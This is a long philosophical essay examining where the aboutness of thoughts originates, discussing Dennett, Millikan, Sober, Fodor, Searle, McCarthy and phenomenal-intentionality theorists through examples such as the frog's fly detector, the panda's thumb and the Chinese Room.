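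The circle is vicious only if selection's purposes *consist* in our interpretations. We need the concept of a year to say that a piece of granite is a billion years old, but the granite would be just as old if nobody had the concept. Dennett sometimes treats purposes as independent of us in the same way, as when he writes that without intentional language we would miss "the pattern that was there". He could say that selection has purposes because an interpreter *would* do well to describe it as having them, even if nobody ever does, just as salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

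This version also helps with the "lone thinker", a case that Adams and Aizawa say Dennett never properly addresses. If thoughts had content only because somebody else interpreted them, a thinker with no one else around would have thoughts about nothing. But its thoughts can have content without an interpreter if the pattern in its behaviour is enough.

But avoiding the circle this way leads back to the original choice. The pattern in natural selection consists of facts about which variants left more copies and why. If such facts are enough to make our states about things, then our aboutness is original, because nothing with aboutness had to supply it. If they are not enough, and functions depend on the mind-set of the intentional stance, as Dennett says near the end of his essay, then the explanation is circular again. Searle also thinks that functions depend on observers, but he avoids the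 circle because he doesn't explain minds by their functions. Millikan avoids it by making the design stance more basic than the intentional stance, so that facts about selection come before interpretation.

### Whether minds and selection differ only in degree

In 1993 Dennett replied to two critics, Jon Ringen and Bennett. Ringen, a philosopher, argued that biologists can say why selection favoured a trait without attributing a mind to the process. For example, they can test whether a wading bird's long legs spread because they kept its feathers dry or because they attracted mates by comparing how birds with legs of different lengths survive and breed, without asking what Mother Nature had in mind. Bennett argued that we can work out what an animal thinks without knowing how it evolved.

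Dennett thought that both critics were wrong, and that a single kind of explanation covers minds and natural selection. If both were right, he wrote, there could be a theory of evolution without intentionality and a theory of intentionality without evolution.

Bennett gives evolution a role, but not the one Dennett wants. Suppose we have seen an animal run, climb and swim to get food, and we predict that it will now dig for some. We need a reason to think that its past behaviour was more than a coincidence. Evolution can provide one, because the animal's ancestors passed on mechanisms that survived by making their owners good at getting food. Learning can provide another. In both cases we have already decided that the animal wants food, and the history gives us a reason to rely on that description but doesn't give the animal's states any aboutness.

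Ringen offered Dennett a choice between a neo-Darwinian view, which reduces purposes to mechanism or eliminates them, and an Aristotelian view, which holds that purposes are real and irreducible. Dennett declined both. He said that a genuinely purposive system would respond appropriately to new circumstances on principle, not just by chance. Natural selection does not do this because it can only filter the variations that turn up.

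Ringen's example was a parasite that castrates snails. He thought principles of optimal design predict how the snails will evolve in response. Dennett replied that the best response may never appear. The parasite might then drive the snails to extinction and die out with them, or the two might continue indefinitely in a rough balance. Dennett thinks people fall short of the ideal too, and that there are only better and worse approximations to it, just as there are no frictionless bearings. He thinks minds seem different in kind from natural selection largely because selection is so slow.

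This is a reasonable account of how reliably minds and selection find good solutions, but finding good solutions reliably isn't the same as having aboutness. A river usually gets round a fallen tree, and we don't conclude that it has even faint thoughts about trees. Bennett anticipated this problem when he discussed thermostats. He wrote that even when something is a matter of degree, there can be things that "fall right off the bottom end ...". The comparison with bearings also doesn't show that anything is derived. Every real bearing has some friction, but it doesn't get its smoothness from another bearing, and an imperfectly rational creature need not get its aboutness from something else.

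Suppose, however, that Dennett is right that selection is a borderline case of intentionality, as some early animals were borderline mammals. Original intentionality would still exist whether or not we counted selection as having intentionality, because the first thing to count as having it would have got it from something that didn't count.

Dennett therefore can't escape the dilemma by appealing to degrees. He can still claim that no sharp boundary separates minds from the rest of nature, and even that all our aboutness is derived, if he accepts that selection literally has original aboutness. But selection represents nothing and can't be mistaken, and we can explain what it does without supposing that it recognises anything. More plausibly, organisms were the first things to have aboutness, and selection helped to produce it without having any itself.

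## Whether natural selection fixes what a thought means

Organisms could have original intentionality even if natural selection has none. But a theory that explains content by selection has to explain both where aboutness came from and what each state is about. A frog's ancestors survived by catching flies, and every fly they caught was also food and a small, dark, moving thing. If the history of frogs favours none of these descriptions over the others, selection would explain why a frog has a signal that helps it eat, but the signal would have no single content.

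### The frog and the pellet

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published a study of the signals that travel from a frog's eye to its brain. Some of the nerve fibres respond strongly when something small and dark moves across the frog's field of view, and the frog flicks out its tongue, often catching a fly. It will also catch and swallow a lead pellet tossed past it.

Dennett points out that where we place the mistake depends on what we take the signal to mean. If it means "fly", the eye has sent the brain a false signal. If it means "dark patch moving across the retina", the signal is correct, and the mistake comes later, when the brain treats the patch as something to eat. As with the quarters and slugs, we can also keep adding alternatives to the content with "or" until the signal can never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

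Teleosemanticists try to solve the problem by asking what helped the frog's ancestors. Suppose an ancestral frog flicked its tongue at 100 dark specks, of which 70 were flies and 30 were drifting bits of plant. Only the flies benefited the frog. Millikan argues that the signal does not mean "speck" or "shadow on the retina", because neither plays a direct part in the steps from a tongue flick to the next generation of frogs.

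But specks did play an earlier part. A frog surrounded by motionless flies does not flick at them and can starve. The frog's ancestors therefore depended on two regularities. Moving specks set off the signal, and flicking at moving specks often brought in food. Millikan takes the content from the second regularity. Someone who takes it from the first will say that the signal means "speck", and can still agree with her about every event in the history of frogs. So a theory of content needs a rule about which part of the history counts, as well as the history itself. Millikan's rule counts the frog's response to the pellet as a mistake, which is a good reason to adopt it. But that reason comes from what we want a theory of content to do, not from a further fact about selection.

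### A detector that is nearly always wrong

Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve cells that are especially sensitive to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg reasoned that before there were churches and suspension bridges, almost nothing in the landscape had this kind of symmetry except another animal facing the viewer. He suggested that the cells alert an animal when something, such as a predator, rival or mate, may be looking at it. When the cells fire, the animal normally turns towards the pattern, and a fish also prepares to flee.

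A fish that flees from every symmetrical pattern will flee from many harmless things, but this may still be a good policy. Suppose that staying put when there is a predator costs the fish 1,000 times as much as fleeing when there is none, and that a fish which flees always escapes. Let *p* be the chance that a given pattern belongs to a predator. Fleeing wastes one unit of effort whenever there is no predator, so its average cost is 1 − *p*. Staying has an average cost of 1,000*p*. Fleeing is the better choice when

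1,000*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/1,001,

which is about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that the cells fire 1,000 times. Two of the patterns belong to predators, 98 belong to other animals that face the fish, and 900 belong to leaves, reflections and the like. If the fish flees every time, it loses 998 units. If it never flees, it loses 2,000. A slower and more careful detector that gave no false alarms but missed one of the two predators would cost it 1,000, which is no improvement. Selection could therefore favour the crude detector, although its accuracy depends entirely on what we say it detects:

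| What the signal means | Times correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Vertical symmetry | 1,000 |
| An animal is facing me | 100 |
| There is a predator | 2 |
| There may well be enough risk to flee | 1,000 |

These invented figures rule out the simple theory that a signal means whatever usually sets it off. A predator detector can be wrong 99.8 per cent of the time and still do its job. A theory based on selection can allow for this, because the whole benefit of fleeing comes from escaping the two real predators.

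The last line of the table is harder for such a theory. The same history supports both "there is a predator" and "there is enough risk to flee", but the fish is wrong about the leaves only if its signal means the first. Burge distinguishes practical success from accuracy. The fish does well to flee from a leaf, but that doesn't settle whether the signal it acted on was true or false. Dennett thinks we understand the cells better if we connect them with predators than if we stop at symmetry. But he denies that there is any principled way to specify their exact content beyond what we can support by working out how they normally help the animal.

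### The panda's thumb and the missing manual

Dennett holds that the same is true of biological functions in general, and his best-known example is the panda's thumb. Pandas grip bamboo with what looks like an extra digit but is anatomically, as Gould explained, an enlarged wrist bone. Dennett concludes that the thumb "was no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb". Nothing records what an evolved part is for, so we can judge its function only by what it does well.

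Dennett (1990) argues in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that a record of the design process would not help much either in settling what something is for. In 1900 divers found a complicated set of bronze gears in an ancient Greek shipwreck near Antikythera. Historians had no statement from the maker, but they decided that it was almost certainly a model of the movements of the planets because the gears turn at rates that would have made it a good one. Dennett thinks a statement from the maker would not have settled the matter, just as it would not for the failed watch that makes a superb paperweight. He extends this to the fossil record, which can show how a feature arose but, in his view, can't settle what it is for.

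The panda's thumb is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The bone descends from an ordinary wrist bone, and selection enlarged it because it helped pandas grip. The first fact is about the bone's ancestry and the second is about its function, so they don't compete. Millikan adds that when a part moves from one job to another, selection usually favours it for both jobs during the changeover. Its function may be unclear for a period, but she considers this temporary and uninteresting.

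In a more troubling example, Dennett imagines a tribe whose members say "glug" when they come across an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. All the gas they have met is methane, but they know no chemistry. A visitor then shows them some acetylene, another gas made of hydrogen and carbon, and they call it "glug". Whether they are right depends on whether the word means "gas of this general kind" or only "methane", and nothing they have said or done favours either answer. A chemistry lesson would make them choose, but it would also change what they believe. Dennett concludes that "there is nothing to tell".

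This seems right, and it concerns adults with a language rather than frogs. But it would be just as true if the tribe's intentionality were wholly original, because its members would still never have had occasion to distinguish methane from acetylene.

### Millikan's case that the gaps are local

Millikan and Dennett agree that selection matters to the mind but disagree about how definite our thoughts are. Millikan traces the disagreement to her view that the design stance is more basic than the intentional stance. She thinks we are entitled to talk about an animal's beliefs only because selection designed the animal in a certain way.

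She supports this with an argument about prediction. Suppose a few ink marks on a sheet of paper match some streets in Stockholm. We have no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city unless we think somebody drew it as a map. Similarly, if an animal has behaved sensibly a few times, we have no reason to expect more sensible behaviour unless we think something shaped it to behave that way. Selection is the obvious candidate, because such finely adjusted behaviour would be extremely unlikely to arise by accident.

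The argument is convincing about prediction but doesn't yet show that selection makes content definite. Bennett also used evolution to justify predictions about what an animal will do, but denied that we need evolution to work out what the animal thinks. Millikan therefore needs another argument, about how far indeterminacy can spread.

Dennett often appeals to Quine and Davidson, who held that the meaning of each belief depends on the meanings of many others. On this view, an interpreter could reassign the meanings of a person's words all at once, offsetting each change with others, and still make sense of everything the person said. Millikan replies that the functions that selection gives to things can't be reassigned in this way. Selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, so there is no network of meanings to reassign.

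Millikan accepts that smaller gaps exist. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates, and a response in an animal's brain might likewise be a compromise between two kinds of information the animal needs for different purposes. It may be impossible to say whether the frog's signal means "fly", "nutrition" or a particular kind of protein. Human perception can also fail to have one definite object. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, but the viewer sees a single picture, which she thinks is neither definitely the left one nor definitely the right one. A person who has unknowingly met identical twins may have thoughts that are not definitely about either of them. But these gaps do not make the person's other thoughts indefinite.

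Millikan can also explain how we have thoughts about things our ancestors never met. She says selection designed her digestive system to digest French fries and chocolate mousse, because they are among the things that a system with its general task has to deal with. Similarly, a general ability to keep track of kinds of thing would cover the batteries on a shopping list. This is plausible, but it makes the content of a new thought depend on how we describe the general ability. If the tribe's ability is to keep track of kinds of gas, we still need to know whether they have been tracking methane or the broader kind.

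A passage by Rosenberg, which Dennett quotes in a footnote, raises a difficulty for Millikan's claim that selection leaves no room for reassigning functions. Some biologists object that selection tests an organ only together with the rest of the animal. We can therefore change the function we assign to one part, make adjustments elsewhere, and arrive at an animal that is just as fit. For example, the frog behaves the same way whether we say that its eye detects flies and its brain directs the tongue at them, or that its eye detects specks and its brain directs the tongue at them on the chance that they are flies.

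This is quite close to the reassignment that Quine described, so Millikan rules it out too quickly. Her conclusion is easier to defend, because moving a task from the frog's eye to its brain doesn't change what its heart is for. Selection can also favor one animal over another that differs in only one part, such as a frog with a slightly different eye, and this limits how freely we can reassign tasks from one part to another.

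### Cryptograms with two solutions

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote to Dennett about his essay in 1986. He largely agreed with Dennett about Searle, but thought the philosophers' examples were misleading. McCarthy (1986) argued that artifacts with two good interpretations are rare and arise only where a problem has some symmetry. The vending machine is one such case, because the coins of two countries happened to have the same measurements.

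He compared interpretation to solving a cryptogram, in which each letter of a message stands for another letter. The mathematician Claude Shannon had shown why a long cryptogram almost never has a second solution. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to pair the letters of the alphabet. But very few strings of letters make sense in English. Roughly speaking, each extra letter in a message cuts the proportion of strings that make sense to a ninth of what it was. For a message of *N* letters, we should therefore expect about

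4 × 10²⁶ / 9ᴺ

wrong solutions that nevertheless read as English. With 20 letters this comes to about 30 million. With 28 letters it is slightly less than one, and with 100 letters it is less than one in 10⁶⁸. Philosophers had imagined a chemistry book that was also a novel in some other language. McCarthy thought that this was about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to rush away from his nose.

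He concluded that a reasonably elaborate robot would have only one intentional interpretation. The argument works well against wholesale reinterpretation. A person's words and actions over many years are a very long message. An interpreter who read all her thoughts about chemistry as thoughts about love affairs would soon fail to make sense of what she did in the laboratory.

McCarthy's own exceptions show that the argument leaves some meanings open. He had found second solutions to two short sentences and challenged Dennett to do the same. One sentence was "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). The letter *m* occurs only once in it and *f* doesn't occur at all, so a solver could just as well read "fort" (strong) for "mort" (dead) and leave the rest of the message unchanged. McCarthy allowed for cases in which everything is settled "except for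 some minor detail", but a single letter can greatly change what a sentence means.

"Fly" and "food" are alternatives of this smaller kind. A longer message helps a codebreaker because a wrong solution eventually produces nonsense. But when flies and food always turn up together, more observations of a frog help only if the frog does something that separates the two, such as rejecting a fly that tastes bad. Complicated animals have more ways of doing this, so we should expect their states to have more definite content than a frog's.

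McCarthy's letter describes a child at an early stage of the same process. His thirteen-month-old son Timothy said "wah-wah" when he saw a dog, a cat, some other ground animal or a picture of an animal, and also when he heard barking. Any single translation of the word would be hard to defend. As a child starts to ask for the dog, look for it behind the sofa and refuse to accept a cat instead, most of the possible translations can be ruled out.

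### Whether selection explains why anyone has a trait

Nanay raises two objections that are more basic than the question of how finely selection can distinguish between functions, because they would apply even if every trait had a single obvious use. He directs them at Dennett, but they also threaten any theory on which a history of selection gives a state its content.

One objection begins with the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who argued that mutation and inheritance produce traits, while selection only removes individuals that lack them. Suppose a mutation gives a useful trait to a sister but not her brother. The brother dies young, while the sister has a daughter who inherits the trait. We can explain why the daughter has the trait by citing her mother's mutation and its inheritance. Her uncle's death seems irrelevant, but on this view selection consists of deaths like his.

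Karen Neander replied that this is true only of selection that does not build on its earlier results. For example, if one kind of clay crystal grows faster than the others in a pool, it may eventually be the only kind left, but its structure will not have changed. Cumulative selection, which does build on its earlier results, affects which new variants are likely to appear.

Suppose a useful organ requires two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million, and the population stays at a million animals. If only one animal in each generation carries the first mutation, the chance that its offspring will also have the second is about one in a million. But if selection has spread the first mutation to every animal, we should expect about one animal with both in every generation. The first mutation could spread that far only because animals without it left fewer descendants. Their deaths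 therefore help to explain why any animals have the organ.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "selection". The philosopher David Hull defined it as repeated cycles in which things make copies of themselves and their surroundings affect how many copies they make. Copying with errors is part of selection in this sense, so it would be odd to say that mutation explains traits and selection does not. Nanay thinks, however, that Sober and Neander both use the word only for the weeding out, and that they disagree about what this can explain.

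Sober's claim is also narrow. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, takes it to be that selection can't explain why an individual has the traits it does instead of *that very individual* having different ones. If the uncle had lived and his relatives had done better, other animals would have been born, but the daughter would not have existed with different traits. Nanay had earlier argued that selection can explain an individual's traits when resources are limited, but Helgeson thinks this argument doesn't address Sober's position. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, objects to Sober's argument itself because it would make the power of a biological explanation depend on whether a person could have had different parents. Birch attributes this odd result to a faulty test of explanatory relevance.

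Teleosemantics can be defended whichever side is right. A defender needs to say that hearts are common because earlier hearts pumped blood, and Sober accepts explanations of why a trait is common in a population. Nanay concedes that a population-level explanation would be enough for Dennett if one were available, and concludes only that Dennett relies on a controversial claim about selection as a negative force. That conclusion is fair, but Neander's point about cumulative selection seems to give Dennett what he needs.

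### Picking out hearts without mentioning their function

The other objection concerns how we sort traits into types. A history of selection can give a function to a heart beating now only if we can group that heart with earlier ones, and Nanay argues that we can't do this without mentioning the function we wanted to explain.

Descent is the most promising way to group organs into types, especially if we require that copies of the same genes helped build the organs and that the organs developed in a similar way. Nanay argues against this by comparing eyes with forelimbs. An eagle's eyes and forelimbs both descend from those of an ancient amphibian. We call the eyes of both animals eyes, but we call the eagle's forelimb a wing and the amphibian's a leg. He says the only relevant difference is that selection favoured eyes for the same thing throughout, while it favoured forelimbs first for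 walking and later for flying. If so, we have used function to decide where one type ends and another begins.

Neander and Rosenberg answered that we can divide a line of descent wherever the pressures of selection changed. The history of selection then determines a trait's type and its function together, so neither has to be identified before the other. Capraru (2018) points out in *Note on the Individuation of Biological Traits* that Paul Griffiths had already proposed to avoid the circle by describing such histories without functional categories.

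Nanay (2012) replies in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* that lines of descent also presuppose types. When he says that his heart belongs to the same line as his mother's heart, he has already picked out one of her organs as a heart.

This reply seems to confuse how we describe a line of descent with what makes it one. A clerk can trace a photocopy back through earlier copies without knowing whether the document is a lease or a will. Similarly, an embryologist could in principle follow the copied genes and the growth of tissues from one generation to the next, and find which part of the mother's body corresponds to a given part of the child's, without using the word "heart". But most genes affect many parts of the body, so there may be several ways to match the parts. *Adaptationism and trait individuation* describes how to divide organisms into traits as "an open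 and unsolved problem". Nanay has found a gap in the theory, but he hasn't shown that any way of filling it would be circular.

Nanay's own theory of function would also make content harder to explain. He bases a heart's function only on what that individual heart would do if things were slightly different. Pumping is its function if there is a fairly close possible situation in which it pumps and thereby helps the animal survive or reproduce, and that situation is closer to reality than any in which it pumps without helping. A heart that has stopped can still meet this condition, so the theory allows for malfunction.

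Neander and Rosenberg object that the theory gives the wrong result for adults who can't digest lactose. Digesting it would benefit them, so the theory seems to imply that part of their body is malfunctioning, even where the inability is normal for people of their ancestry. Nanay answers that which situations count as close depends on what we want to explain. Situations in which the person digests lactose are not close if we hold the person's body fixed, but they may be if we hold the surroundings fixed and ask how a different body would cope with them. He regards this flexibility as an advantage. But if it extended to the states of a frog's brain, what the frog's signal means would depend on the interests of the biologist who studies it, which would bring back the circle of interpreters.

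### Whether corkscrews have the same problem

Nanay contrasts hearts with artifacts. If someone designs and makes a single corkscrew, the design and the function belong to the same object, so we need no types. Most corkscrews come from factories, where the designer thought about a type and each corkscrew has its function as a member of that type. Nanay says this is unproblematic too. The contrast with hearts is his reason for saying that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not.

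Factories may not avoid the difficulty. Suppose a machine jams and turns out a corkscrew with a straight spike instead of a spiral. We want to call it a defective corkscrew, but it has neither the shape of a corkscrew nor the ability to open bottles. If we say it is a corkscrew because it is supposed to open bottles, we have again used the function to pick out the type. The natural answer is that it came off a production line that somebody set up to make corkscrews. That classifies it by its origin, as the appeal to descent classifies hearts.

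The makers' thoughts do help to separate one type of artifact from another. A manufacturer can decide that everything the line produces from Monday will be a letter opener, and that decision marks a boundary between the types. No such decision separated legs from wings. But the manufacturer's decision depends on thoughts that already have content, so a theory that explains content can't use it at the first step.

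Hearts and corkscrews also differ in when they get their functions. The first corkscrew was for opening bottles as soon as somebody made it. Sober discussed the first stegosaurus with plates on its back, assuming that a mutation produced them and that selection later favoured them because they kept the animal cool. He preferred to say that the plates became an adaptation only in its descendants. If we apply this to the brain, the first frog whose eye responded to specks had a useful signal that was not yet about anything.

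Some philosophers find this hard to accept and propose that a trait has a function if it regularly contributes to a biological goal, such as survival. *Rethinking Functions*, a blog post defending this view, reverses the usual order by arguing that selection can favour an effect because the effect is already a function. *Selection is Inescapable* replies that the rival view has the same trouble with new traits, because a trait can't contribute *regularly* the first time it does anything. It adds that a widespread disease can stop an organ from working reliably in most of a population without changing what the organ is for. The difficulty with new traits is probably tolerable for a theory of content, since few people have firm views about whether the first frog to detect specks was thinking of food.

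### Traits that always occur together

Fodor's argument against "selection for" would make all these refinements pointless. Hearts that pump also thump, and the two have always gone together. Fodor argued in 2008 that only two things could make it true that selection favoured hearts for pumping rather than thumping: a mind that chooses hearts for pumping, as a breeder chooses sheep for their wool, or a law of nature that pumping increases fitness and thumping does not. But no mind does the selecting in nature, and Fodor denied that there are any such laws. Being big, for instance, is not in general better than being small, and many animals of both kinds are successful. If there is neither a mind nor a law, there is no fact about what selection favoured a trait for.

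Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, answers that "selection for" is a claim about causes. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it do better on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* the trait only if having it causes them to do better. Sober had illustrated the difference with a toy in which a child shakes marbles through a sieve with round holes. If the round marbles are all red and the square ones are all other colours, only red marbles fall through. The toy selects red marbles, but it selects them for being round, since a round green marble would have fallen through too.

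Fodor accepted that shape matters in the toy sieve and colour does not, and he explained this by how the toy works. Sober replies that this concedes the argument. Fodor had said that only minds and laws could settle which property matters, but a sieve is neither. If the workings of a sieve can settle it, so can the workings of a body, which can make it true that the heart's pumping matters and its thumping does not.

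Sober also thinks there are suitable laws, provided we include the circumstances in them. His example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 theory of sex ratios. Suppose a generation contains 100 males and 200 females, who mate at random and have 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has six offspring and the average female has three. A parent with five sons and five daughters can then expect 45 grandchildren, while a parent with two sons and eight daughters can expect 36. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, selection will favour producing equal numbers over producing more daughters. This conclusion follows mathematically from the conditions, in any species that meets them.

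Fodor compared success in evolution to getting rich. People get rich by inheritance, talent, luck or highway robbery, so he argued that there can't be a general theory of getting rich. Sober agrees that different cases of selection have little in common, but he doesn't think a theory needs them to. Physics has separate laws for gravity and electricity, and a single set of laws for how any force affects motion. Biology likewise has separate models for the different circumstances in which selection arises, and general principles about what happens once it does.

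Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar point about causes in the *Boston Review* in 2010, when they reviewed a book in which Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument. Dennett instead denies, in Fodor's terms, that choosing for a reason requires a mind. He had written in 1988 that selection chose hearts "for their excellence as blood circulators, not for the captivating rhythm of their beating". Sober's answer is safer, because it treats the choice as ordinary cause and effect and attributes no intentionality to selection.

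The causal answer defeats Fodor's general argument and settles some of the questions about the frog. Catching flies would not have helped if they had contained no nutrients. Catching other insects would have helped if they had been just as nutritious and had moved in the same way. Being food therefore mattered in a way that being a fly did not, although the two went together in the frog's surroundings.

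But the test can't settle whether the signal means "food" or "protein of a certain kind" if such protein is what made the flies nutritious. These are two descriptions of one cause, and no change to the flies would remove the nutrition while leaving everything that made them nutritious. Nor can the test settle whether the signal means "food" or "speck", because both were real causes at different stages of the same process. Sober shows that selection distinguishes causes from mere accompaniments, as it does with the heart's pumping and thumping, but a theory of content must also specify which cause the signal is about and exactly how to describe it.

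## Other places where the chain could end

Natural selection explains how aboutness could have arisen, but it doesn't settle on its own whether a frog's signal means "food" or "speck". Philosophers dissatisfied with this have looked for the source of aboutness in the biology of the brain, conscious experience, social life and even single cells. A source can end the chain only if its aboutness doesn't derive from that of something else. We can also ask whether a proposal explains how a state can be mistaken and have one content rather than another, and whether it implies that the right creatures have thoughts.

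### The biology of the brain

Searle thinks the chain ends in the brain. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he calls human and animal intentionality "a product of causal features of the brain" and assumes that this is an empirical fact. On his view, brains produce thoughts much as stomachs digest food. A neuron needn't be about anything, so the brain doesn't derive its intentionality from its parts. Anything else that had thoughts would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

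Searle's Chinese Room is an argument against the rival view that running the right program is enough for a mind. In it, a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle concluded that programs respond only to the form of symbols, and that rules about form are never enough for meaning. Some critics answered that the whole room understands Chinese, although the man doesn't. Searle thought it ridiculous that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man alone did not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he added that if processing information were enough for a mind, his stomach might have one, since we could describe digestion as information processing too. Even if Searle is right, he has shown only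 that running a program isn't enough, and he still has to say which feature of a brain is.

Searle never explained how brains produce intentionality. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, notes that Searle expected scientists to discover this, and that some philosophers call his account hollow. Zenon Pylyshyn complained that Searle treated intentionality as a kind of stuff the brain secretes. Margaret Boden pointed out that what we understand about the brain concerns the information its cells carry, and that the cells' biochemistry matters to psychology only because it lets them carry it.

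These complaints show only that Searle's account is incomplete. Aspirin relieved pain for about seventy years before anyone found out how, and brains could likewise be the original source of aboutness even if nobody knows how they produce it. But doctors could at least tell which pills worked. Searle gives us no way to tell which other things share the brain's powers, because he doesn't say what those powers are. His account is therefore little help in deciding whether an octopus has them, since its nervous system is laid out very differently from ours.

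Evolution raises another difficulty for Searle, who allows that something could behave exactly like a person and understand nothing. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it seems unable to favour real understanding over a mindless substitute that produces the same behaviour. Searle's reasonable answer is that selection can only favour traits that actually arise. A plastic pump would circulate blood as well as a heart does, but selection could not favour it because no animal ever grew one.

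Searle argued that only consciousness can make content determinate. In his view, no facts about unconscious brain processes could settle whether someone is thinking of a man as Jones or as the Mad Strangler. An unconscious belief would then have its content only because it can produce conscious thoughts. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle had built consciousness into his notion of thinking of something in a particular way. If Searle is right, however, the source of content is whatever part of brain biology makes us conscious, rather than brain biology in general.

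### Conscious experience

Several philosophers end the chain at *phenomenal* consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) distinguishes three strengths of this view. In the weakest version, some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them. For example, anyone who has a certain reddish, cube-like experience automatically represents a red cube. In the strongest version, all aboutness is of this kind. Most defenders, including Uriah Kriegel and David Bourget, hold the intermediate view that all other aboutness derives at least partly from experience.

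Some defenders, such as White (2026), hold that experience comes first and gives rise to aboutness. Others, such as Angela Mendelovici, hold that having the experience and representing the cube are the same thing. On both views, the chain would end with the experience, because it doesn't borrow its aboutness from anything else.

The view also accounts for error. Suppose it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped on your left. Charles Siewert argues that this experience is accurate if there is such a thing there and inaccurate if there isn't, without anyone having to interpret it. Brie Gertler replied that the state might have its content first, and that having this content might produce the experience. Siewert's example is compatible with either view, and if Gertler's is right, we still don't know where the content came from.

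Defenders make their boldest claim about determinacy. Quine asked what makes a word mean "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part", given that wherever there is one there is the other. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth might be unable to tell which of the two we were thinking about. We seem to know, and defenders say this is because we experience the two thoughts differently. But if the physical facts determine our experiences, and our experiences determine the content of our thoughts, then the physical facts determine that content too, and a clever enough Martian could work it out. So anyone who says that experience determines content but the physical facts don't must also say that the physical facts don't determine experience, which is dualism, and few of Dennett's opponents want to accept that.

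The argument also depends on each thought having a distinctive feel. Mendelovici gives the example of a figure with a thousand sides and one with a million. Both look like circles, so if thinking of one feels different from thinking of the other, the difference isn't in the mental picture. Some people report such differences and others don't. Robert Wilson twice tried thinking that George Bush was President. The first time, the thought came with images and sounds of a speech on CNN. After a short walk, he had the same thought and noticed nothing of the kind. Mendelovici and Bourget both think that thoughts have rather little experience of their own. That seems right for thoughts about democracy or square roots, but it means that experience alone can't give such thoughts definite contents.

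The best-known difficulty concerns beliefs that a person isn't thinking about. Five minutes ago you probably believed that monkeys like bananas, but believing it involved no conscious experience. Mendelovici, Galen Strawson and David Pitt accept that the belief was therefore not about anything. They consider it only a readiness to have a conscious thought that would be about something. Searle and Bourget say that the belief had content, derived from the thoughts it could produce. Christopher Peacocke objected that a man may sincerely think that women are as able as men whenever he considers the matter, and still treat them as less able. We would naturally say that he has a sexist belief, although all his conscious thoughts on the matter contradict it.

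Kriegel appeals to an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts about the world. The man has an unconscious sexist belief if this interpreter would say so, and the belief gets its content from the interpreter's conscious states. But no such interpreter exists, and it is hard to see how a real belief could get its content from thoughts that nobody ever has. A map, by contrast, can get its content from a cartographer who exists. Kriegel could reply that the facts about the man guarantee what the interpreter would say. In that case, those facts seem to give the belief its content, and we could leave the interpreter out.

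Psychologists also describe unconscious processes that no one could bring to mind, such as those that use vision to guide a hand towards a cup. Bourget and Pitt suggest that some of these may involve experiences we aren't aware of. Sam Coleman has made a similar suggestion, and wrote about unconscious thought again in a 2025 paper. The suggestion saves the theory but leaves it without its main support in these cases, because the evidence that experience brings aboutness with it comes mainly from attending to our own experiences, and nobody can attend to these.

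Kriegel also argues from our ability to think about things that don't exist, such as Bigfoot. Nothing can stand in a relation to what isn't there, so thinking about something can't consist in a relation to it. He concludes that thinking about something is a feature of the thinker alone, and that experience is the best candidate for that feature. Brandl, in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience*, objects that this begs the question against theories that start from information in the environment. Those theories have their own explanation of missing objects, in which a system whose function is to signal enemies, for example, can go off when there are none.

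The two sides disagree most deeply about whether experience can end the chain. Woodward holds that causal relations alone can never make one thing be about another. Rosenberg (2015), in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion*, replies in effect that experience has the same problem, since conscious images and silent speech are just more items in the brain, and we can ask of each what makes it about anything. Wittgenstein's example of a picture of an old man on a steep path, leaning on a stick, supports Rosenberg, because the picture could equally well show the man climbing up or sliding down backwards. A mental image can be ambiguous in the same way. It is less clear that the experience of seeing a red cube can be, because it is difficult even to describe that experience without mentioning a cube.

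### Communities

Haugeland placed original intentionality in the community rather than in anyone's head. Veit quotes his description of it as "part of a way of life engendered and maintained by communal conformism". A piece of wood is a bishop because chess players treat some moves with it as allowed and others as forbidden. Robert Brandom developed this idea for language. Someone who says "That's a dog" is committed, for example, to its being an animal, and other people can challenge the claim or hold the speaker to it. For Brandom, the sentence gets its content from what entitles people to say it and what it commits them to.

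Appealing to a community's norms works better than appealing to natural selection for distinguishing contents that always went together in the past. A frog never has to distinguish flies from food, but people who use both words can agree that a poisoned fly is a fly and isn't food. Community norms also explain some errors, because adults correct a child who calls a cat a dog. They have more trouble with errors that everybody shares, as when people agreed that whales were fish. Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne stress that a true statement has to fit how things are, whatever the community accepts. Brandom's supporters can reply that communities have ways of checking what they say, such as cutting up a whale and looking for gills. But describing how people find their mistakes doesn't explain why the truth of what they say depends on whales in the first place.

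The account also leaves out many creatures. Haugeland's version excludes all animals, and even people who grew up in isolation, so a dog that digs where it buried a bone yesterday would have no thoughts about the bone.

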